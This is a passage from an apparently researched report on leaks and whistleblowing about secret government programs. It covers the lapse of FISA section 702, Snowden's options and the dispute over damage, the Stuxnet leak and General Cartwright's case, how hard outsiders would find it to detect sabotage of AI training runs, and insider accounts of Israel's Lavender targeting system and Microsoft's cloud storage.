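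PCLOB judged section 702 more favorably than the phone program. In July 2014 it reported that the core of the program was lawful and valuable, and it counted about 30 cases in which section 702 information had first alerted officials to a terrorist or plot. Its main concerns were collection outside that core and searches for Americans' messages. Congress renewed the law in 2018 without a general warrant requirement. The government estimated that it had 89,138 targets in 2013, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), citing the government's annual statistics, reports that it had 349,823 by 2025.

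The leak affected some criminal trials. The Justice Department had assured the Supreme Court that it told defendants when evidence came from section 702, but officials discovered in 2013 that prosecutors had not been doing so. They then notified several people, including Agron Hasbajrami, who was already in prison for trying to support terrorism. He brought a challenge, and in December 2024 a federal trial judge ruled that the FBI generally needed a warrant to search for an American's messages, but refused to exclude the evidence against him. The surveillance court has rejected the warrant argument, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, so the FBI did not have to change its practice.

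In April 2024 an amendment to require warrants failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The two-year renewal that followed wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into law and widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told senators that the second change vastly expanded the potential reach of the surveillance. Klein (2026), a former PCLOB chairman, testified the same day that the reforms were working, citing the Justice Department inspector general's finding of substantially fewer improper searches. Klein opposed requiring a court order for the searches and considered their effect on privacy modest.

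The FBI's own count supports Klein's claim that searches have declined. The bureau reported 119,383 searches for Americans' data in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. But Goitein pointed out that the FBI had failed to track all of its searches, so the true numbers may be much higher. Even if searches have declined, a supporter of warrants can still object that the FBI approves its own searches.

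The law came up for renewal again in April 2026, and this time Congress agreed only to short extensions. Republican leaders lost votes on a five-year renewal and on the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded, then settled for an extension to April 30 (Michigan Public, 2026). The House passed a three-year bill on April 29, but the Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026). Both chambers then agreed to extend the law for another six weeks (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026).

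In early June, the FISA surveillance law lost most of its Democratic support because Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to run the intelligence agencies. A procedural vote failed in the Senate on June 5, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported that the House failed to pass a short extension on June 11. The law expired the next day.

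The surveillance continued. Orders already in force remain valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, and the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March. The Brennan Center calculates that this approval lasts until March 17, 2027. Companies must still obey the government's directives. In June, two Republican committee chairs asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill any gap.

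In November 2026 the heads of the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department asked Congress to restore the law. Some members hoped to do so through the annual defense bill, before the new Democratic majorities took over in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted Congress to act before then because a renewal in 2027 would look very different. Wyden wanted to wait for the same reason, and said he had never felt so close to real reform, in an interview for *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill. Negotiators had not settled the question by mid-November.

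The lapse is section 702's biggest setback since 2008, but Snowden's documents were at most a distant cause. In the spring, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the court's March 2026 order within 15 days. That order keeps the program running and is the most important recent document about it, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported in December that the order was still unpublished. Congress has therefore argued over renewal for months while voters could not read the ruling.

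Companies provided some of the practical protection. Google and Yahoo encrypted the links between their data centers after learning of the NSA's taps, and several messaging services adopted end-to-end encryption, which prevents them from reading their users' messages. The government can still use a section 702 order to obtain account details and connection records from a company, but not the text of messages the company cannot decrypt.

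### Whether Snowden could have used internal channels

President Obama said in August 2013 that Snowden had other avenues, and cited the whistleblower directive he had signed in October 2012. The directive did not cover contractors' employees such as Snowden. He could have filed an urgent concern under the 1998 procedure, but he could have lost his job for it and had no effective remedy. Snowden has also pointed to the prosecution of Thomas Drake.

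Snowden told the European Parliament in March 2014 that he had reported the surveillance programs to more than ten officials, none of whom acted. The NSA replied that it could find only one relevant email, dated April 5, 2013. In it, Snowden asked the agency's lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute, and a lawyer answered that it could not. Snowden's email did not mention the programs. Records that Vice News obtained in 2016 showed that the NSA's public account had been incomplete and that Snowden had also spoken in person with a compliance official, who remembered a complaint about trick questions in a training test. No document has surfaced in which Snowden reports the programs as wrongdoing.

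The dates also weaken his case. He contacted Greenwald four months before that email and sent Poitras a link to an encrypted file five days before it. Whatever he told colleagues, his only surviving written question came after he had decided to go to the press.

A formal complaint would probably have achieved little. Disagreements about policy do not qualify as urgent concerns, and the government could have answered any claim of illegality by citing 34 court orders. George Ellard, then the NSA's inspector general, said in 2014 that his office might have explained to Snowden his "misperceptions". A false statement to Congress does qualify as an urgent concern, so Snowden could have reported Clapper's answer to Wyden. But that complaint would have ended up with the intelligence committees, whose members already knew the answer was false.

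Snowden could also have gone to Wyden, who agreed with him. Senators cannot be prosecuted for what they say on the Senate floor, and in 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee hearing. Wyden had known about the phone program for years and had not used the protection to disclose it, so the internal route would most likely have produced another secret conversation about that program. The argument does not extend to everything Snowden took, because starting a debate about Americans' phone records did not require revealing how the NSA spied on foreign militaries.

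### The dispute over the damage

In its *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (September 2016), the House Intelligence Committee called Snowden's leak the largest and most damaging public release of classified information in US intelligence history. The committee put the number of documents at 1.5 million. It said the vast majority had nothing to do with programs affecting individual privacy and concerned military, defense and intelligence programs of interest to American adversaries. It also described Snowden as a disgruntled employee whose managers had reprimanded him two weeks before he began downloading files. The committee adopted the full review unanimously.

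A redacted version of the review followed in December. According to the House Intelligence Committee, a Pentagon assessment had identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of them involving military capabilities whose disclosure to Russia or China would put troops in greater danger. The committee also alleged that Snowden had been in contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow. It blacked out much of its evidence on both points.

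Gellman replied in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* and called the summary "aggressively dishonest". He was an interested party because he had received the archive, but he found errors that anyone could check. The committee accused Snowden of lying about earning a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen the Maryland record showing that Snowden passed the test in 2004. The summary appeared a day after human rights groups began a campaign for Snowden's pardon. Snowden has denied cooperating with Russia and says he gave all his documents to journalists in Hong Kong and took none to Moscow.

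Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The 1.5 million figure is the government's estimate of how many documents Snowden removed, while the archive he gave to Poitras and Gellman held about 50,000, and journalists published only part of that. The committee may well be right that most of the larger set concerned military matters. But the unpublished files did little of the harm the committee feared unless an adversary obtained them, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether one did. Some published stories also fit the committee's charge. In June 2013, Snowden told the South China Morning Post that the United States had hacked computers in Hong Kong and mainland China, a disclosure unrelated to Americans' privacy.

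The officials who said the leak caused damage had also misjudged the value of the phone program, or at least overstated it in public. That is a reason to ask them for evidence, but not to assume the leak did no damage. Eric Holder, who was attorney general when prosecutors charged Snowden, said in 2016 that Snowden had performed a public service by starting the debate. Holder also thought that the leak had harmed American interests and that Snowden should return to stand trial.

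### What it cost Snowden

Prosecutors filed a sealed complaint on June 14, 2013, charging Snowden with one count of theft of government property and two counts under the Espionage Act. Each count carried up to ten years in prison. The State Department had canceled his passport by the time he flew from Hong Kong to Moscow on June 23. He says he had meant to continue to Latin America, but he spent more than five weeks in the airport before Russia granted him temporary asylum. President Vladimir Putin made him a Russian citizen in September 2022.

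Snowden has said he would return for a trial in which he could tell a jury why he acted. The Espionage Act does not allow that defense, so he has stayed away. Living under the protection of an authoritarian government has damaged his credibility, since critics can ask what he gave in exchange.

The government recovered Snowden's earnings without arresting him. It sued in September 2019, on the day his memoir *Permanent Record* came out. The suit argued that he had not submitted the book for the review his CIA and NSA secrecy agreements required, so the government did not have to show that the book contained any secrets. A judge ruled for the government that December, and in 2020 the court awarded it more than $5.2 million from the book and paid speeches.

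### Why reform reached one program and not the other

Before Snowden's disclosures, USA Today had reported in May 2006, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls. Two of the three phone companies it named denied taking part, officials would not confirm the story, and Congress gave the companies immunity from lawsuits in 2008. The story was largely right but had little effect. In 2013 the Guardian was able to print a court order with a judge's signature, and within days the government confirmed that the program existed. An engineer who described a secret AI program from memory would be in much the same position as USA Today's sources.

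The order also named a company, which gave its customers grounds to sue. As a customer, the ACLU did not have to guess whether the government held its records, unlike the plaintiffs in the section 702 challenge that the Supreme Court had dismissed four months before the leak. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, also used the disclosures to challenge the NSA's tapping of internet cables, but an appeals court dismissed its case in 2021 under the state secrets privilege, despite the leaked evidence.

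Reform also depended on two conditions unrelated to Snowden. Section 215 had an expiry date, so opponents only had to block its renewal, which is far easier than repealing a law. And PCLOB's members had clearances and enough independence to check the claim that the program stopped attacks. They found that it had not, which left its defenders with little to justify the intrusion. Section 702 also had an expiry date, but it was renewed twice because the board found that it worked and its official targets were foreigners, who cannot vote.

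A secret AI program could easily lack all of these conditions. An agency that uses a model to choose targets abroad may rely on authority that never expires, and the people targeted can rarely sue in an American court. If no independent body has tested the model, a leaked manual would show that it exists but not whether it works.

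## The leak about Stuxnet and the prosecution of General Cartwright

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the closest precedent for exposing covert sabotage of a rival's technology. Security companies found the worm in 2010 without help from insiders. Two years later, American officials told reporters who had built it. Prosecutors charged only one person over those conversations, the retired four-star general James Cartwright.

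A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and the rotor inside breaks easily. Stuxnet took over the industrial computers that controlled the machines. An early version closed valves to raise the gas pressure while showing operators a loop of normal readings. A later version sped the rotors up by about a third for 15 minutes and, a month later, slowed them almost to a standstill. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) argued that the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose to make them wear out early, because Iran's engineers were used to breakdowns. Around the start of 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed.

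### What outsiders learned from the code

VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian security company, came across the worm in June 2010, and larger companies then analyzed it. Someone had uploaded the early version to a public malware-scanning site in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Symantec, an American security company, later concluded that work on that version had begun by November 2005. Langner thought outsiders might never have found the worm if the attackers had not switched to a conspicuous version, which copied itself across networks and used several previously unknown flaws in Windows.

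The code showed what the worm was for. In *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, Symantec analysts Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) described how it reprogrammed industrial controllers and hid the changes from operators. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) matched the motor speeds in the code to Iran's main type of centrifuge. They also had an independent record of the damage from international nuclear inspectors, who visited Natanz and reported every quarter how many machines were running. Between November 2009 and February 2010, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one part of the plant.

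Even so, Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet only a "reasonable explanation" for the damage, because they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor equipment the worm looked for. Three years later, Langner wrote that no outsider knew how many controllers it had infected. Stuxnet's complexity suggested that a government had made it, but the code did not show which government or who had given the order.

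### What officials told David Sanger

David Sanger of The New York Times supplied those answers on June 1, 2012, in an article that D'Ascanio (2015) reprinted much of in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. Participants in the program told him that it was called Olympic Games, that it had begun under President Bush, and that the NSA and a secret Israeli unit had written the worm. President Obama had sped up the attacks and let them continue after the worm escaped onto the internet. That month The Washington Post, citing official sources, also reported that American and Israeli experts were responsible (Small Wars Journal, *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts*, 2012).

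Sanger's sources described a conversation in the White House Situation Room that no analyst could have learned about from the worm. But readers had to trust unnamed people, and the US government had never admitted using such a weapon. Some of what the sources said also fits poorly with the outside evidence. They said that an attack in the summer of 2010 had knocked out nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but the inspectors' figures put a loss of that size several months earlier. They also blamed the worm's escape on a programming error, which Langner listed among the popular misconceptions about Stuxnet because the later version was built to spread. Officials who attended the meetings may have known who made each decision but misunderstood the engineering.

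The central claim was easier to believe because the code had been public for almost two years. If an official had described the operation in 2009, a reporter would have had no code to check the account against, and Iran might have dismissed it as boasting.

### The case against Cartwright

Within days of Sanger's article, Attorney General Eric Holder ordered a criminal investigation. Members of Congress had accused the White House of leaking secrets to help Obama win reelection. Investigators collected tens of thousands of documents and interviewed scores of current and former officials, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland (*Former Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Pleads Guilty*).

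Cartwright was the second-highest officer in the US military until August 2011. Earlier, as head of Strategic Command, he had helped present the plan for the worm to Bush. When FBI agents interviewed him on November 2, 2012, he denied giving secrets to reporters or confirming them, and he named other officials who might have known the information in Sanger's book. After the agents showed him his own emails, he told them "you got me" and soon afterward lost consciousness. Three days later he returned and highlighted the passages he had provided or confirmed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2017).

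The case then made little visible progress for years. The Washington Post's *Leak investigation stalls amid fears of confirming U.S.-Israel operation* (2015) reported that a trial might force the government to acknowledge what it had done with Israel. On October 17, 2016, Cartwright pleaded guilty to one count of making false statements to the FBI, which spared him an Espionage Act charge and the government a public trial. Sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months in prison, but prosecutors asked for two years in a public memorandum that never named the program.

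Cartwright admitted in his plea papers that he had provided and confirmed top secret information to Sanger and had confirmed some to Daniel Klaidman, then a reporter for Newsweek. In *Sentencing Memorandum on Behalf of James E. Cartwright*, his lawyers Craig, Sloan and Gants (2017) argued that he had been trying to keep more damaging secrets out of print. News organizations often discuss a sensitive story with senior officials before publishing it, and the officials may persuade them to leave out details. Sanger wrote to the judge that he had already written much of his book, that the White House had advised him to approach Cartwright, and that Cartwright's warnings had strongly influenced what he left out.

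Prosecutors replied that only authorized officials hold such discussions. Cartwright had retired, and he told nobody in government about his talks with Sanger. He also had not mentioned this purpose in either FBI interview, though it would have been his best defense. He told agents that he had become "hooked" on talking to reporters, and prosecutors thought he probably wanted flattering coverage.

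The two accounts are partly compatible, since Cartwright could have confirmed some secrets while asking Sanger to omit others. His lies are harder to explain if he believed the White House had approved the conversations. The prosecutors also said they had found no evidence that any other US official had given either reporter classified information. That is hard to accept, because Cartwright was probably one of many sources. Sanger's article cited several participants in secret meetings. His book thanked people at the White House, the State Department and the CIA, and said that almost every senior member of the president's national security team had talked to him, though some of those interviews were presumably authorized.

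### The pardon and junior leakers

Obama pardoned Cartwright on January 17, 2017, before the judge could sentence him. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Grant of Clemency* covered every offense arising from the facts in his plea papers, so a later administration could not charge him for the disclosures themselves. The Jewish Press' *Obama Pardons General Who Leaked US-Israel Cyberattack on Iran's Nukes* (2017) quoted a White House official who told the Post that "Motive matters," an argument that a junior leaker charged under the Espionage Act cannot make to a jury.

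In The Intercept's *Obama's Pardon of Gen. James Cartwright Is a New Twist* (2017), defense lawyer Abbe Lowell called the pardon evidence of "completely unequal treatment" of accused leakers. His client Stephen Kim, a State Department official, had received 13 months in prison for discussing a single report on North Korea. Prosecutors had tried to treat Cartwright more like other defendants by seeking two years, which they said was in the middle of the range for recent cases. They failed because the president knew Cartwright well and disagreed with them.

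His rank helped in other ways. Eight current and former senior officials signed a joint letter asking the judge for clemency. A reporter might consult a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs about what to leave out of a story, but probably wouldn't ask a 25-year-old analyst. The operation's sensitivity is a weaker explanation for his lenient treatment, because prosecutors took Jeffrey Sterling to trial over another secret operation against Iran's nuclear program. Cartwright still lost his security clearance and a substantial income, and he spent four years under investigation.

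### No clear abuse and few signs of reform

The leak about Stuxnet did not expose an obvious crime or a lie to overseers. The law professor Steve Vladeck doubted, in Just Security's *Why the Cartwright Pardon is More Important Than the Manning Commutation*, that anyone could portray Cartwright or the other Stuxnet sources as whistleblowers. Two presidents had ordered the attacks, and the people who described them to Sanger mostly seemed proud of them. One American official, for example, suggested that the fake normal readings might have been the most brilliant part of the code.

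There were still good reasons for a public debate. Breaking another country's equipment in peacetime may violate the United Nations Charter, and the worm infected computers far from Natanz. Albright and colleagues had warned in December 2010 that hostile countries might feel justified in attacking American facilities in return, so outsiders could debate the danger before any official spoke. The officials revealed which presidents had accepted that danger, five months before a presidential election. Voters need that information to hold anyone responsible.

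The clearest official response was to tighten secrecy. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, added a question about leaks to the polygraph tests that intelligence agencies give their staff. He also asked the intelligence community's inspector general to lead investigations of selected leaks that the Justice Department declined to prosecute.

Some rules for cyber operations also changed after Sanger's story. In October 2012 Obama signed a secret directive that required presidential approval for operations likely to have serious consequences. The public read it only because Snowden leaked it. In January 2013 Congress began requiring quarterly briefings on the military's cyber operations, and in 2017 it also required written notice of sensitive ones within 48 hours. The dates alone are weak evidence that the story caused any of these changes, since cyber operations were growing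 quickly anyway. The briefings are also closed, so the public does not learn about new operations from them.

### Whether outsiders could detect sabotage of AI

Governments may have similar reasons to sabotage AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how major powers could deter each other from pursuing destabilizing AI projects by threatening to disable them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and say they are analyzing the idea rather than advocating attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the concern that such a standoff is stable only if countries can see into each other's projects and can sabotage them, and that it is hard to predict whether either condition will hold.

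A government that wants to deter a rival has to reveal its capabilities to that rival, though it can do so privately. If it only wants to slow the rival down, it has every reason to hide the attack. For example, it could corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, so that the model performs worse than it should.

The nearest known precedent is fast16, malware used in 2005. It spread across networks and altered the results of software for high-precision calculations, which could have caused anything from faulty research to badly damaged equipment, according to a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026). In April 2026, about 21 years after its use, Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk of the security company SentinelOne published their discovery of what it did. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware 'Fast16' Linked to US-Iran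 Cyber Tensions* reports that leaked NSA hacking tools contained a reference to the malware and that the United States may have developed it. The leaked reference was a clue to its origin, but researchers still had to find the code and work out its purpose.

A corrupted training run could be even harder for outsiders to find. Stuxnet and fast16 copied themselves, which gave researchers a better chance of obtaining a sample. If someone altered the training code at one company, the evidence might exist only on that company's machines. Its engineers could check their logs and repeat part of the computation, but they would first have to suspect an attack. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and a disappointing model could look like the result of a poor research decision. Stuxnet's planners expected the same confusion, and one told Sanger they thought the Iranians would blame bad parts, bad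 engineering or incompetence.

A victim that discovered sabotage of its AI training runs might keep it secret to avoid looking weak, as Iran played down its losses from Stuxnet. Outsiders could check Iran's statements about Natanz against the inspectors' reports, but no international inspectors publish quarterly figures on the progress of AI training runs.

Failing data centers would be easier to notice. A fire or a long power outage affects customers and the local utility, and the manufacturer of a faulty part would want to know whether its other customers were at risk. Investigators might eventually prove that someone had tampered with the equipment, but they would still have trouble proving who ordered it, as they did with Stuxnet.

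### Why a supporter of the operation stays silent

Only an insider is likely to identify the person who ordered the sabotage, and most insiders probably approve of it. They may believe they are preventing an Iranian bomb or stopping a rival from building a dangerous AI system first. The damage falls on foreigners, and talking could warn the target or provoke retaliation. If the president has approved the operation and informed Congress as the law requires, an insider who only considers it unwise has no urgent concern to report. Sanger's sources spoke after the worm had become public, and they would have had much more reason to stay silent about an attack that nobody had detected.

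Some insiders could change their minds, especially if an operation spread beyond its target. When Stuxnet escaped, one of Obama's briefers blamed a change the Israelis had made to the code and said it was unclear whether Americans had taken part in that change. An AI researcher whose employer helps a government find weaknesses in a rival's systems might also object sooner than a career intelligence officer, because the researcher never chose that kind of work.

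But the researcher would have to know what the work was for. Before the attack on Natanz, officials tested the worm on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered, and they divided the tests among several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not figure out the plan. A researcher asked only to find a flaw in widely used training software might never learn that a government had used the flaw for sabotage.

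## Israeli AI targeting and surveillance described by insiders

Israeli intelligence officers who used AI to choose targets in Gaza knew what their work was for. In April 2024 six of them told journalists about Lavender, software that scored people in Gaza as suspected militants. In August 2025 other insiders revealed that Israeli military intelligence kept intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. For this second story, the journalists also had internal company documents.

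### How the officers said Lavender worked

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported the first disclosure in *‘Lavender’* for +972 Magazine, which Israeli and Palestinian journalists run together, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. The six intelligence officers had served in the war that followed Hamas' attack of October 7, 2023, and had been directly involved in using AI to find people to kill. Abraham named none of them and identified some by a single letter.

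According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on information about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features these people shared, then looked for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

A high score therefore meant that someone resembled a militant, but it wasn't evidence that they had done anything. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police officers, civil defense workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. One source who had worked with the team that trained the software said the examples of militants it learned from included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he considered civilians. He thought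 this made the system more likely to pick out other civilians.

Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. The figure is one of the four from the story that readers have repeated most often, but B., a senior officer, called it a peak. B. said the total depended on where commanders set the threshold, which they lowered on days when they ran short of targets.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If a tenth of 37,000 people were marked in error, that would be 3,700 people, though the real number could be quite different. The error rate probably rose whenever commanders lowered the threshold to get more targets, because a lower threshold lets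 in weaker matches. The 90 percent figure also depends on what the staff counted as correct. Abraham's article refers in one place to affiliation with Hamas and in another to membership of its armed wing, and many people in Gaza worked for the Hamas government without being fighters.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings had no women in their ranks. He could often do this by listening to a voice. He said he had "zero added value as a human" beyond stamping his approval. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked person had entered the family home, which the air force could then bomb. Two officers said the army had allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Three described a strike that destroyed a family's house while the intended target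 was elsewhere.

Some of the officers defended parts of this. One argued that an army at war has no time to build a case against every junior militant and has to accept some errors. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army could attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, and that commanders weigh the expected harm to civilians for each strike rather than by category. It also denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

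Much of this answer concerns what the rules require, while the officers described what they did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) found the two accounts partly consistent for this reason. Both sides agree that software gathered information on suspected militants and that a person looked at the result before a strike, but they disagree about whether that person did any real checking.

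The officers and the army contradict each other on whether the army had software that predicts who is a militant, and there is evidence besides the officers' word. In 2023 the head of the data science and AI center at Unit 8200, Israel's equivalent of the NSA, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University. According to Abraham, who obtained footage and slides, the commander described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants and said his staff ranked the results and chose a threshold. He said the army had used it in May 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and he stressed that people made the final decisions. The army may have meant that ranking someone is different from identifying them, or it may have stopped using the machine, but it gave neither explanation in its statement.

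### Claims that rest on testimony alone

The limit on civilian deaths also has some outside support. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on October 7, 2023, let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed military records. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed on October 7 but said its conduct remained lawful.

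| Claim | Who made it to Abraham | Other published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The army had software that ranked people by likeness to known militants | All six officers | The 2023 lecture and slides |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | None |
| About 10 percent were errors | Officers describing an internal check | None |
| An officer spent 20 seconds on each check | One officer | None |
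| A strike on a junior militant could kill 15 or 20 civilians | Two officers, one for each figure | The New York Times' report of an order |

The three claims supported only by the insiders' accounts are the ones that would show whether humans really controlled Lavender. They may well be true, because several officers admitted to conduct that reflected badly on themselves, which people seldom invent. One said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

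The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. But the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another officer, A., said the permissive limits on civilian deaths lasted for most of his service. The two officers may have served in different units or at different times, but readers can't check because the details that would settle it could also identify them.

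Anonymity also makes it hard to tell how many independent witnesses there are. Four officers who each saw 37,000 names on a screen would corroborate one another more than four who heard the number at the same briefing, and Abraham may know which happened. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defense research institute RUSI, concluded that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) was more confident, concluding that Lavender and three other Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations and risked breaches of the laws of war.

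### Why the sources stayed anonymous

*+972 and Local Call*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, reports that Abraham described two kinds of source. Some had enlisted or returned to duty after October 7, came to believe they were taking part in atrocities, and wanted Israelis to know. Others talked freely because they saw nothing wrong with what they had done. Only the first group are whistleblowers in the usual sense. B. gave a different reason, saying he had come to think that killing so many people in Gaza would make Israelis less safe.

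The insiders risked prison, whatever their motives. Anat Kamm, a former Israeli soldier, copied more than 2,000 military documents and gave them to a reporter at the newspaper Haaretz. She spent over two years in prison, although the military censor had cleared the resulting story. Insiders who talk without handing over documents are safer, but they provide less proof, as Snowden's case showed.

Military censorship weakens the evidence further. Israeli news organizations must submit stories on military matters to the censor before publication and may not reveal what was removed. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told GIJN that censors blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700 others, and that both figures more than doubled in 2024. He was more worried about the stories that journalists never investigate because they expect the censor to stop them. The missing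 documents, dates and unit names in the Lavender article could mean that the sources had none to give, that Abraham was protecting his sources, or that the censor objected.

### Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud

The second disclosure had stronger evidence. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, published with Local Call and the Guardian on August 6, 2025, drew on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence and on a cache of internal Microsoft documents that the Guardian obtained.

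Unit 8200 had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects. Its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's calls, which was more than military servers could hold. He met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021, and engineers from both organizations then built a separate area for the unit within Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Israeli sources said the project aimed to store "a million calls an hour." This let officers listen to past calls by people who were not under suspicion when they made them.

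The documents suggested that by July 2025 Microsoft held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio. Dozens of other Israeli units also bought Microsoft's services, and the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. The most serious allegation came from three Israeli intelligence sources, who said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Another source said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the recordings for one. Several sources insisted that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

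In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned in an internal opinion that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of the surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military went further after publication and said Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

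### What Microsoft could inspect

After a first review, Microsoft announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence to date that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On August 15, nine days after the new story, Microsoft (2025) opened a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling and noted that its standard terms prohibited storing calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians.

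On September 25, 50 days after the Guardian's story, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Defense Ministry. Smith explained in his message, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, that investigators had read Microsoft's own financial records, internal documents, emails and messages. They had not opened any of the ministry's files, because the company promises customers that it won't. They still found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

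That finding is hard to reconcile with the military's August statement. It is a reason to give less weight to a denial the same spokesperson's office issues without evidence, though it does not confirm the officers' account of Lavender.

The review could show how much storage the ministry used, but not what was in it. Microsoft therefore never confirmed for itself that the files were recordings of Palestinians, or that anyone had used them to plan a strike. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources outside the company had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its promise to customers.

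Microsoft's staff in Israel may have been another obstacle. Davies and Abraham (2026) reported in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* that senior executives feared some employees there had not been open with headquarters about what they knew. Several who managed the unit's projects had served in it or were still reservists. The Institute for Human Rights and Business concluded in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026) that the first review had cleared the company partly because the best-informed people had disclosed the least to investigators.

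IHRB also wrote that journalism, not internal criticism or whistleblowing, had triggered Microsoft's actions. The company's formal channels did not trigger them, but the journalism depended on Microsoft insiders and their documents. Without those sources, Microsoft would still have been relying on a review that found nothing.

### The employees who protested

Microsoft employees had been publicly objecting for more than a year to the company's business with the Israeli military, which their group, No Azure for Apartheid, wanted it to end. Google employees had objected publicly in 2018 to Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract. In May 2025 an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at Microsoft's annual conference, and the company fired him. In late August protesters occupied Smith's office in Redmond, Washington (The National, 2026). Microsoft fired four employees over that month's protests,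 two of them for the sit-in, and cited serious breaches of company policy.

In a statement carried by TechYes, Hossam Nasr, an organizer whom Microsoft had fired in 2024 after a vigil for Palestinians, pointed out that the company withdrew the services within a month of the sit-in. The second review was already under way when the sit-in took place, and Smith credited the Guardian. The protests, along with questions from investors, probably made the story harder to ignore. But the protesters had relied mostly on public information, and only the leaked documents showed a specific use that Microsoft's terms prohibited.

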